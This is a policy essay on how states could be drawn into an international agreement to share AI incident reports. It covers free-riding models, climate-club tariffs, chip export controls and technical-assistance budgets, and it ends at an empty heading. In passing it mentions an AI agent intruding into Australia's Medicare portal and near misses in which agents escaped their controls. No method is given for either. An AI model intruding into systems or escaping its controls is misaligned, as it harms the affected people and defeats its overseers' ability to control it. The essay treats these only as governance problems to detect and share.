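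A company that wants several countries to approve a merger often signs a waiver that lets their competition authorities discuss its confidential documents. An AI developer could sign a similar waiver to avoid answering the same question in a different format for each country. The authorities would then notice if it had told them different things. A company with something to hide would probably refuse to sign for that reason, so waivers would mainly speed up cases that were already going well.

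Courts may support demands of this kind. On 30 October 2026, judges in London rejected challenges by Meta, X and TikTok to information notices from Ofcom. They held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, as long as its decision is rational, and that companies must prove any excessive burden with evidence (The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026)). The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom send notices to anyone it believes has the information, which could include a company's local suppliers. The ruling is a useful precedent for Britain, but it doesn't help a regulator whose target has no staff or assets in the regulator's country.

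### Whether a large market is enough

Some supporters of strict rules see little need for help from other governments, because a government with a large market can make obedience a condition of entry. The clearest evidence comes from Brazil, which did not need American help to make X comply. X closed its office there in August 2024 during a dispute over court orders, and a Supreme Court judge ordered the service blocked because it no longer had a legal representative in the country. X named a new representative in September and finished paying its fines in early October, and the court let it return.

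EU regulators have similar leverage. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X is challenging the decision in court, but in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. The threat to its European business was enough to make X, an American company, negotiate while it was still suing.

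The argument is stronger when a regulator wants a company to change what it offers locally than when it needs to know what happened on a server abroad. Europe could restrict Grok for European users without American help, but French investigators could not make American officials question X's staff. A country can threaten to exclude a company that withholds its logs, but it still has to trust that the logs it receives are complete. Market access also gives a country little leverage over a company like Clearview, which takes residents' data without needing them as customers.

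Small countries need cooperation most, because a developer loses less by leaving a small market. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer €30 million a year, and the developer earns €5 million a year in a small country and €500 million in a large bloc. It will probably obey the bloc and leave the small country. If ten such small countries adopted the same rule and accepted the same documents, the developer would have reason to stay, since it would earn €50 million from them against the €30 million cost. A small country can also copy a large bloc's rule and benefit from work the developer has already done to comply, if the developer doesn't limit its changes to the bloc.

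Companies don't always make concessions to countries with sizeable markets. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news, Google agreed to pay about C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from its Canadian services in August 2023.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken the threat further. DeepSeek had published R1's weights ten days before the Italian order, and nobody could recall the copies. That hardly mattered for the Garante's purpose, because someone who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to China. But it would matter a great deal if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A regulator can still act against cloud companies, download sites and businesses that offer the model in its territory. The Commission has done something similar with tools that make fake nude images, by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they protect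 users (Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*). However, regulators have to stop the most dangerous models before release, when the developer's own government usually has the most power.

The threat of retaliation makes it riskier for a jurisdiction to act alone. In July 2025 the United States announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. In December, weeks after the fine on X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The American government has since applied to intervene on X's side in the EU's General Court, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The EU has not dropped its cases, but its regulators must now also consider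 how the United States will respond.

If several governments issued the same order on the same day, they would be harder to punish than one acting alone, and each could cite the others' findings when accused of targeting American companies. The coalition would end if any of them dropped its case in return for a private trade deal.

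## What makes states join an agreement

A government that drops its case against a foreign AI company in return for a trade deal still benefits if other governments win theirs. Similarly, a country that never reports an AI incident can still read other countries' warnings. Economists call this free-riding, and much of what they know about it comes from studying environmental treaties.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside body can force a state to keep a treaty. A treaty therefore lasts only if no member would do better by leaving, and it stops growing when no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

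### Free-riding in numbers

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a worked example of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution a country removes is worth 10 to every country. A country that removes q units pays the whole cost, 0.125 × q². Acting alone, it stops at 40 units, because each further unit would cost it more than the 10 it gets back. Treaty members also count the benefits to each other, so they remove more.

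| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

When three of the ten countries have joined the treaty, a country outside it gets a payoff of 6,200. It would get only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain, although every country would be far better off if all ten joined.

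The number of members depends on the assumed costs and benefits, and in other versions of the model it ranges from none to all. A treaty among many countries tends to attract most of them only when it changes little. The nuclear notification convention has well over 100 members, but it requires little of a country that has no accident. An AI agreement limited to warnings would also require little. One that required new reporting laws, access to developers' logs and quarterly compute data would be closer to the pollution case.

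### A test for a single state

A government deciding whether to join can compare four things. E is the value of excludable information, which only members receive. A is the assistance that comes with membership, and T is the value of the trade restrictions that a member avoids. C is the cost of membership, including staff, new laws and the risk to the country's own developers. If everyone receives warnings worth W, then:

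member's payoff = W + E + A − C

outsider's payoff = W − T

W appears in both lines and drops out of the comparison, so the state joins if E + A + T > C.

With invented values of E = 3, A = 1, T = 0 and C = 5, the gains from joining total 4, which is less than C, so the state stays out even if it finds the warnings useful. If members restrict trade with outsiders and T rises to 2, the gains total 6 and the state joins.

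Nobody can measure these values precisely, and a trade ministry will probably weigh them differently from an AI regulator. But the test helps match the remedy to the reason a state stays out. A state without staff or laws needs a larger A, while a territory that profits from secrecy has a high C and needs a larger E or T. For a state that sees the scheme as a rival's tool, raising T to 2 won't help if giving in to the threat would embarrass the government enough to raise C from 5 to 8.

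### What members could keep to themselves

Organisers who want more states to join will be tempted to send warnings only to members. If they restricted warnings worth 2 that everyone now receives, E would rise from 3 to 5, and the state in the example would join without any trade restriction. Until it joined, though, a hospital there might not hear about a dangerous agent that members already knew how to block. Members would be less safe too, because the agent could keep attacking them from that state's servers.

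| For everyone | For members only |
|---|---|
| The model involved, what it did and whether it is still running | The full incident file, including the developer's logs |
| Network addresses, file names and other traces to look for | The right to ask other members' regulators for evidence |
| How to block the system or fix the fault | Results of joint tests and shared experts |
| A short account of serious near misses | Detailed near-miss reports, incident statistics and compute totals |

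Near misses are the hardest incidents to decide how widely to share. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its controls would help other governments test their own systems, but it could also help someone repeat the escape. That risk is a security reason to restrict the details, separate from any wish to attract members by offering them access.

Securities regulators use the IOSCO memorandum heavily, which suggests that the right to request evidence can be a substantial benefit by itself. But IOSCO also pressured holdouts, so it is unclear how many regulators would have signed for the information alone. An AI regulator with few cases would value the right less than a securities regulator does.

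### The climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) modelled a climate agreement whose members penalise non-members. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, using a tax or tradable permits. Members would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, but not on imports from each other.

His model divided the world into 15 regions and tried four minimum carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with tariffs from 0 to 10%. For each combination, a computer searched for a stable group of members, meaning one where no set of regions could do better for themselves by joining or leaving together.

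Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, tariffs of about 2% or more were enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With a $25 carbon price and the other rich countries already in, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club with no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if the club had a 4% tariff.

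The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with the price, while the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. An AI agreement could have the same problem. A penalty that persuades a government to name a contact point may be far too small to make it hand over its largest developer's logs.

Nordhaus also considered a narrower penalty, a duty based on the carbon in each imported product, and found that it did little to raise participation. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a duty would barely affect its coal power stations. In AI, a ban on chatbots from non-members would likewise have little effect on a country that exports none.

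The model has important limits, most of which Nordhaus raises himself. It assumes that governments maximise national income and ignore ideology. It also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which looks less plausible after the tariff disputes of 2025 and 2026. Uniform tariffs would conflict with existing trade law, so he proposes amending it to permit them and forbid retaliation. He warns of serious danger to the trading system and offers the results as an extended example, not a draft treaty. The results are therefore good evidence of how incentives could work, but only weakly suggest that governments would agree to create them.

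### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Barrett (1999) lists protecting the ozone layer among the problems that, in their basic form, resemble a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Yet every UN member state has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that damage the layer.

Article 4 of the protocol required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990. Later bans covered exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports from non-members of products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Members could exempt a non-member that kept to the protocol's limits and reported its data, so a country could avoid the bans without signing.

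The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This protected early members from bearing the cost while the largest users stayed out. It also meant the trade ban would cover most of the market from the start, which made T large for everyone still outside.

It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to the protocol's success. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is a common example of a country that feared for its exports. But a fund agreed in 1990 paid developing countries' costs, and chemical companies were producing substitutes, so C was falling as T rose. Nearly all the important holdouts joined early, so members had few chances to show how hard they would press a country that refused.

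### Whether chips could play the same part

AI chips are the most obvious candidate for a similar ban because few countries control the supply. Members could instead refuse to sell AI services, such as access to leading models, to users in non-member countries.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI chips | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could members control the supply? | Largely | Largely, for the most advanced chips | Partly, since anyone can download open-weight models |
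| What would a ban cost members? | Fairly little | Large export sales | Customers and influence abroad |
| Could outsiders get round it? | By smuggling | By smuggling, or by renting chips abroad | By hiding their location or switching to another supplier |
| Does the restricted good cause the harm? | Yes | Only when used to build or run a harmful system | Sometimes |

The largest difference between Nordhaus's tariff and a ban on chip exports is the cost to members. In his model, the countries that impose a small tariff gain from it, whereas a government that bans chip exports reduces its own companies' revenue. Those companies will lobby for exceptions, and outsiders who expect exceptions have less reason to join. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

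Nuclear trade shows how a benefit can stop being reserved for members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1992 the main suppliers of that technology agreed to require international inspections of all nuclear activities in any buyer country that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2008 they exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. They did so partly to bring India's civilian reactors under inspection, but the exemption showed other governments that an important enough country could get the benefit without joining.

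Members also need to trust that they will keep their access. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), summarises a closed discussion among officials and experts in July. Participants said many US partners wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. They also said some companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford.

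The membership test depends on how much joining reduces the risk of losing access. Suppose access is worth 2 to a country. If outsiders always lose access and members never do, T is 2. If outsiders have an 80% chance of losing it and members a 30% chance, the difference is 50 percentage points, so T is half of 2, or 1. In the earlier example, the benefit and cost of joining would then both be 5, and the state would have no reason to join.

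Access to chips could therefore persuade countries to join if they want large data centres and can't easily buy chips elsewhere, as with Malaysia. It offers little leverage over China, because the United States already denies China the best chips and China has its own suppliers. It would also do little to persuade poor countries that have no data centres.

### Terms of entry and exit

Organisers can also change the terms of membership, which is often cheaper than adding a reward or a penalty.

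| Feature | Why it can attract states | What can go wrong | An existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | Nobody is bound while most others are free | One large state can block the start | The ozone protocol's two-thirds rule |
| Low entry tier, with later duties | The first step costs little | States stay on the first step | Ten extra years for developing countries in the ozone protocol |
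| Reservations | A state can join despite one objection | Exceptions empty the agreement | The nuclear convention lets states opt out of its dispute procedures |
| Voting rights | Members help to write later rules | Decisions take longer | IOSCO suspended the votes of members that had not signed |
| Exit terms | Joining is less risky if a state can leave | Members leave when the duties become expensive | Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2012 |
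| Regional blocs | Neighbours can share staff and laws | A bloc may act slowly or count twice | EU countries can meet some ozone limits jointly |

If an AI agreement took effect only once its members held a minimum share of the world's computing power, the United States would have a veto. According to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement that required two-thirds could not take effect without the United States but could without China. For an agreement to share warnings, a small number of states would be a better minimum, because warnings are useful even among a few countries, and the nuclear convention needed only three states to take effect.

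An agreement on compute data needs more members, because developers could rent chips in the countries left out. Suppose each other member's data is worth 0.1 to a state. With A = 1, T = 0 and C = 5, a state joins only if more than 40 others do, so no state wants to join first. If the duties begin only once 42 states have ratified, each can ratify without the risk of being bound by them when few others have joined.

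States joining an AI agreement could begin by naming a contact point and sending warnings, then start answering evidence requests after two years and sharing compute data after four. The original text should set those dates, because members that like the easy first stage could otherwise vote against the later ones. States might reserve the right to withhold classified files, but a reservation that let them hide a loss of control over an AI system would defeat the agreement's purpose. A departing state should have to give a year's notice and keep protecting the files it has received.

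Regional arrangements could help small countries in particular. If 2 of the 5 units of C are for an office and technical staff, sharing them among ten neighbours cuts each country's cost from 5 to 3.2. With E = 3 and A = 1, each would then join without any threat.

### Certified jurisdictions and chip tiers

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, applied the trade-ban idea to AI. They proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of individual companies or models, against minimum standards of oversight. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to them, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

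A certificate gives a country a clear target and leaves it free to choose its own laws. The import ban would be much harder to run. Members of the ozone protocol considered banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer would find it even harder to tell whether an uncertified AI system had helped to design a car part or write a shipping contract. Controls on chips would be more practical, but they depend on the few governments that can restrict the supply.

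In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips. Eighteen allies and partners faced few limits, countries under arms embargoes faced a near-total ban, and most of the world faced caps on imports of advanced chips. A country in this middle tier could raise its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Companies there could also qualify for larger purchases by meeting security standards.

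The US AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries outside its top tier, resembled a membership offer, but it gave countries no published test for reaching that tier and didn't require them to share incident reports. It put ten EU countries in the top tier and left out the other 17, although the EU is a single market. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule was withdrawn too early to show whether the caps would have changed other countries' behaviour. Its withdrawal shows that a benefit controlled by one government may disappear after the next election, so a state would be unwise to rewrite its laws in return for one.

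### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's grouping, Pax Silica, aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a think tank's timeline, records that seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, including Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the EU was also among the ten.

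Counts of Pax Silica's current members differ by one. Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) reported 24 signatories in October, with Taiwan participating but not signed on, while ITIF counted 25 in August. The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) described Norway as the fifteenth to join in May, so the June additions would bring the total to 25.

Ten participants signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the technologies and infrastructure the signatories want to protect and sets out plans for working groups, including one on security and resilience. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, the declaration is not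 binding and provides no money. The EU had not signed by 16 November and had expressed reservations about vague definitions and the effect on its freedom to regulate.

Pax Silica's fast growth is weak evidence that states would join a demanding AI agreement, because signing requires so little of them. In Barrett's terms, it is large but so far shallow. Its most concrete benefit is Pax Pass, which is meant to speed up members' shipments of chips and minerals and will start as a pilot in Panama. Participants in the July discussion questioned what else Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap.

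Signing the San Francisco Declaration has not guaranteed easier access to chips. Singapore signed it one day before Washington published the rule that put Singapore among five countries facing special licence requirements for advanced chips. The declaration also gives members no right to incident reports. Australia had been a signatory for six months when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, but it was not entitled to a warning. The new working group on security would be a natural place to discuss such a right, though its members would first have to agree to share information about more than supply-chain risks.

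### Offering a share of the benefits

Benefit-sharing proposals offer states that join benefits such as computing time, access to models or a share of AI revenue. In one version, countries would build the benefit together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a plan by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several research centres for mid-sized economies to pool computing power, data and talent. The plan is meant to reduce dependence on other countries' models, but the partners could also require anyone using the shared computers to report AI incidents. Because the partners would control the pooled resources themselves, a change of government in Washington could not take them away as easily, though the partners would still need to buy chips.

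Health officials have already linked shared information to shared benefits. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories, complaining that companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed that manufacturers using the WHO's virus-sharing system would reserve some vaccines or other products for it and help pay its costs. A government that supplies AI incident reports could similarly ask for the tests and fixes they lead to. Indonesia had more bargaining power than most countries would have in AI, though, because others urgently needed its samples.

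Nordhaus is sceptical of payments between members, because any group can promise itself a larger share. Three countries that split 300 units equally get 100 each. Two of them can propose 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and a later proposal can overturn that division too. This objection is weaker against a fixed entitlement, such as a set number of computing hours for every member that files its reports, than against bargaining over a shared sum.

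### Rival forums and the risk of blocs

Governments had several other AI forums to choose from in the summer of 2026. At their June summit in France, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed incident sharing, among other subjects. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July, but its mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and they saw few clear commitments in the agreement.

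Before the UN meeting, governments ranked help with building their AI capacity first, while most other groups consulted ranked safety first. Many states may therefore join an agreement more for help with AI than for safety. China presented its organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI, and an American-led group that offers mainly security may struggle to compete.

Some participants feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would deepen the division of AI governance into two camps. If membership of an incident-sharing club depended on American chips, a country that relied on Chinese equipment might feel it had to choose a side. If it joined the Chinese camp, it might share incident reports only there, and its warnings might not reach the other camp. Restrictions could also encourage outsiders to build their own supply, which would weaken the threat of exclusion every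 year.

A rival's offer affects whether a state should join if the state can belong to only one group. With E = 3, A = 1, T = 2 and C = 5, joining leaves the state 1 better off than staying out, so a rival that offers 1.5 for an exclusive commitment would win it over. If the state can belong to both groups, the rival's offer doesn't affect the comparison, just as the warnings didn't.

Supporters of clubs can reply that the camps already exist and that refusing to form a club won't remove them. They can also point to the ozone protocol, which penalised outsiders and still ended with every state inside. But any country could escape the ozone ban by meeting published conditions, whereas China can't regain access to the best American chips by sharing incident reports, because Washington restricts those chips for military reasons. A chip-based club would therefore be open to Malaysia or Brazil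 in a way it would not be to China.

Barrett suggests splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, and this seems the better approach for AI too. Every country, including China, could join an agreement to share warnings, with no conditions about chips. A smaller group could exchange logs and compute data, publish its entry conditions, and leave members free to join other forums. The United States could still offer members of that group easier access to chips, as long as countries that lost this access kept receiving the warnings.

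## Technical assistance tied to membership

A warning about a dangerous AI agent helps a country only if someone there can read it and search the right logs. Technical assistance is the money, equipment, training and expert advice that can give a poor state this ability. It can draw a state into an agreement by covering some of the cost of joining, and it can help a willing government do what it has promised. Assistance meant to persuade a government to join should be something it wants, such as hospital equipment, while assistance with compliance should provide whatever the agreement requires, such as a reporting office that no minister would otherwise pay for.

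Organisers must also decide when to provide technical assistance. Providing it before entry lets a state meet the admission requirements. Limiting it to members gives states a reason to join, and stopping it when a member breaks its commitments gives members a reason to keep them. Existing schemes for ozone protection, tax and nuclear technology combine these approaches in different ways.

### The ozone fund

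The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing members for their "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the protocol. If a refrigerator factory switches chemicals, the Fund can pay for new machines, patents and training, but not for repairs the factory needed anyway. If the Fund covers the whole cost of membership, even a small further benefit should persuade a state to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after other members had agreed to create the Fund.

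The Fund's largest current task is to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Members agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The Fund pays factories that make household refrigerators up to $13.76 per kilogram (Multilateral Fund, 2025), so a factory using 20 tonnes of HFCs a year could receive up to $275,200. The Fund can also compensate chemical producers for lost profits and workers for lost jobs.

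A state must ratify the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to qualify for the main funding for cutting HFCs. Some states that have not ratified it have asked for grants to prepare their plans, according to the *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026) by TEAP, the protocol's technical panel. Members receive their money in instalments and must report on how they used each one before receiving the next. When a member breaks its limits, a committee reviews the case and recommends ways to bring it back into compliance. Members can suspend its access to the Multilateral Fund, but the first response listed is more assistance.

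The Multilateral Fund approved $4.49 billion for 144 countries between 1991 and 2025 and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It credits its projects with ending the production and use of about 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do. The Fund's figures rely heavily on what governments report, though scientists can partly check them by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen although countries reported almost no production. The Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for pilot projects in regional monitoring, according to its *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting Executive Committee*.

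In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The technical panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of it. A state that joins in return for assistance risks donors later giving less than it needs.

### Tax officials and their revenue

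The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the OECD hosts, mainly helps countries comply with tax transparency standards. Its staff help governments draft laws, protect taxpayers' data and write requests to foreign tax authorities. The OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity-building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026) reports that the Forum has 172 members, trained more than 20,000 officials in 2025 and has given direct help to over 110 jurisdictions.

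Technical assistance appeals to countries partly because learning to protect data allows them to receive it. Under the standard for automatic exchange, a country that can't yet keep foreign bank data secure may have to send data without receiving any. Help with security can therefore give it access to data that it could not simply buy. An AI agreement could likewise help members build a secure system and then give them access to other members' incident files.

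A separate initiative, Tax Inspectors Without Borders, places experienced auditors in developing countries' tax offices to work on real cases. It has run 165 programmes in 70 jurisdictions and helped raise $2.72 billion since 2015, according to the OECD's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders strengthening tax systems through new South-South co-operation* (2026). The same approach would suit AI incidents, because an official learns more from reading one real agent log with an expert than from a week of lectures.

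The OECD also reports that Global Forum members have identified at least €135 billion in extra revenue since 2009, including €48 billion in developing countries. Governments supply these figures, and the Forum, which runs the assistance programme, publishes them. The totals include money that taxpayers declared voluntarily, some of which they might have declared anyway. No comparison shows what the same countries would have collected without help. The figures are good evidence that governments find tax information valuable, but they don't reliably show how much the training added.

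The gains are also uneven. African countries have identified €4.6 billion since 2009, according to the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes* (2026), while RegFollower (2026), a tax news site, reports more than €29 billion for Latin America. The number of requests officials send is a better sign that they use what they have learned. Developing countries sent 4,659 in 2024, 43% more than the year before, according to VATupdate's *Developing Economies Lead EUR 135 Billion Surge in Global Tax Transparency*.

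Unlike a tax office, an AI authority will have no revenue to show its finance ministry. It succeeds when it stops attacks from spreading, so donors should expect to pay its running costs for longer than they would pay a tax office's.

### Nuclear technology and inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps about 150 countries and territories use nuclear technology for purposes such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. In the 1990s, for example, it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly by releasing sterile males. The agency's members aim to contribute more than €90 million a year to the main fund for this assistance.

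Most of the IAEA's technical assistance has little to do with complying with nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting material to weapons. It works more as a reward, though one only loosely tied to safeguards. Recipients must promise to use the help peacefully, and some projects require inspections, but a country can receive help without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's statute forbids political conditions that are incompatible with the statute, but it allows the board to cut help to a state that breaks its safeguards agreement.

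The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has had little success in changing countries' behaviour by suspending technical assistance. In June 1994 it stopped all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which was obstructing inspections, and North Korea left the agency three days later. In 2007 the board suspended 22 of Iran's 55 projects after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. Both governments cared far more about their nuclear programmes than about the assistance.

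Most figures on results come from the IAEA and the governments it helps, but outsiders have examined the programme too. The US Government Accountability Office criticised the programme's performance measures in 2009. Brown and Kaplow found in a 2014 study that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. States that already wanted weapons may have sought this help, so the study does not prove that the help led them to pursue weapons. The finding is still a reason to be careful about providing computing power, which a ministry could use to study AI incidents or to monitor its critics. Instead of giving members chips, an AI fund could let them run approved tests on computers it controls.

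| | Ozone fund | Tax programme | IAEA cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Covers the cost of joining and complying | Gives the means to comply | Rewards peaceful use |
| Before entry | Some planning help | Some advice and training | Little |
| After a breach | Usually more help first; suspension possible | Usually more help | The board may cut help |
| Who reports results | The Fund and governments, with some checks by atmospheric scientists | Governments, through the OECD | The IAEA and governments, with some outside reviews |

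### What an AI incident authority needs

An incident authority needs staff who can judge a report, lawyers who know what they may send abroad, and someone on call at night. It also needs the forensic skill to reconstruct from logs what an agent did and whether a person told it to. Companies will not send sensitive reports to an insecure inbox, so the authority needs a protected reporting system. It must also be able to test the model involved to find out whether a failure can recur, which requires some compute.

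Most published budgets belong to institutions that do much more than this. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, and Australia committed A$29.9 million to set up its institute. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. A small state doesn't need to match any of them, because it can rely on other countries' tests of the leading models.

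The ozone fund's national offices are a better guide to the cost of a small authority. Each receives at least $60,000 a year. TEAP puts all support for these offices since 1992 at about $210 million, or 5% of what the Fund has approved. The panel also looked at one small country in each of seven size groups and found that basic tasks, such as writing rules and building a data system, took between 33% and 63% of the money for the first stage of HFC cuts. The sample is small, but an AI authority would also have fixed costs, since it needs a law and a secure system however few reports it receives.

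The following first-year package is for a small state with low salaries. The quantities and most of the prices are assumptions. The compute price is roughly the cost per processor-hour of OpenAI's search of its records after the Medicare intrusion.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 people at $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Night and weekend cover | Payments to an existing cyber emergency team | $40,000 |
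| Secure reporting system | Shared software, hosting and a security test | $60,000 |
| Outside forensic experts | 30 days at $1,500 | $45,000 |
| Training at a foreign authority | 4 people at $8,000 | $32,000 |
| Legal drafting | 20 days at $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Access to leading models | Paid accounts | $20,000 |
| Compute for tests | 4,000 processor-hours at $3 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $399,000 |

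The package costs less than one day of OpenAI's search. Providing it to 100 states would cost about $40 million a year, roughly a sixth of what the ozone fund will have available annually from 2027 to 2029.

The four staff could not cover nights and weekends themselves, because keeping one desk open all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people once holidays are included. An existing cyber team could take the first call and wake the AI specialist if necessary. Neighbouring countries could also share forensic experts, as seven West African countries do for air accident investigations through the Banjul Accord Group.

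Donors could pay for the legal drafting and training, worth $62,000, before a state joins. The remaining $337,000 could follow in two instalments. To receive the second, the authority would have to answer test messages on time and send a quarterly return, even if it had no incidents to report. Donors should not pay per incident reported, because the authority could then earn money by forwarding trivial reports.

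If a member later hid a serious incident, the fund could withdraw the member's model access and compute but keep paying for staff and night cover, which other countries need in an emergency. That would cost the member only $32,000 a year. A penalty large enough to matter would have to come from outside the package, such as suspending the member's right to other countries' logs.

### Current offers

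Governments and international organisations already offer help with AI, but apparently none makes it depend on sharing incident reports.

| Provider | What it offers | Link to information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund for AI capacity in developing countries | None in the proposal |
| OECD | A public incident monitor and a common reporting framework, both free | None; governments may use them without reporting |
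| AI safety institutes | Free testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, and joint tests within their network | No duty to share incident files |
| United States | Export packages of American chips, models and services, with possible government finance | Buyers must follow export and security rules, which do not require incident reports |
| China | Courses and workshops for developing countries, and cooperation through its new AI organisation | No published duty to share incidents |

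Most of these offers help countries use AI rather than investigate its failures. A country could receive chips, courses and a national chatbot and still have nobody to respond to a warning. Guterres's fund would be the most natural place for a package like the one above, if governments pay into it. The offers can also disappear. In November 2024 the US Agency for International Development set aside $3.8 million for work on safe AI in partner countries, but the Trump administration dismantled the agency the following year.

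Competition between donors makes conditions harder to impose. Hernandez found in a 2017 study that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans for African countries that received more Chinese aid. If the United States required incident reports in return for chips and China did not, some governments would take the Chinese offer. A small common fund that both countries accepted would avoid this competition, and would be easier to agree on if it paid only for handling warnings.

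### States that profit from staying out

A territory that earns $50 million a year from secretive data centres will not give that up for a $399,000 office. The Kigali Amendment is weaker evidence that money may not be enough. In November, allAfrica listed 22 members of the Montreal Protocol that had still not ratified the amendment, although most could get help if they did. Qatar is on the list, but so are Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan, where war is a likelier explanation than profit.

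Donors could also pay for the lost income. The ozone fund has agreed to pay up to $385 million for China to stop producing one group of chemicals for controlled uses. But compensation can encourage the activity it is meant to end. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical plants produced more of a coolant because they could earn valuable credits by destroying a waste gas that came with it. The ozone fund guards against this with a cut-off date. For most developing countries, it does not pay to convert HFC production capacity added after 1 January 2020. An AI fund would need a similar rule, or territories would open secretive data centres in the hope of being paid to close them. Even with a cut-off date, paying territories to give up secrecy seems a poor use of money when trade penalties could make secrecy less profitable.

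### Conditions and the poorest states

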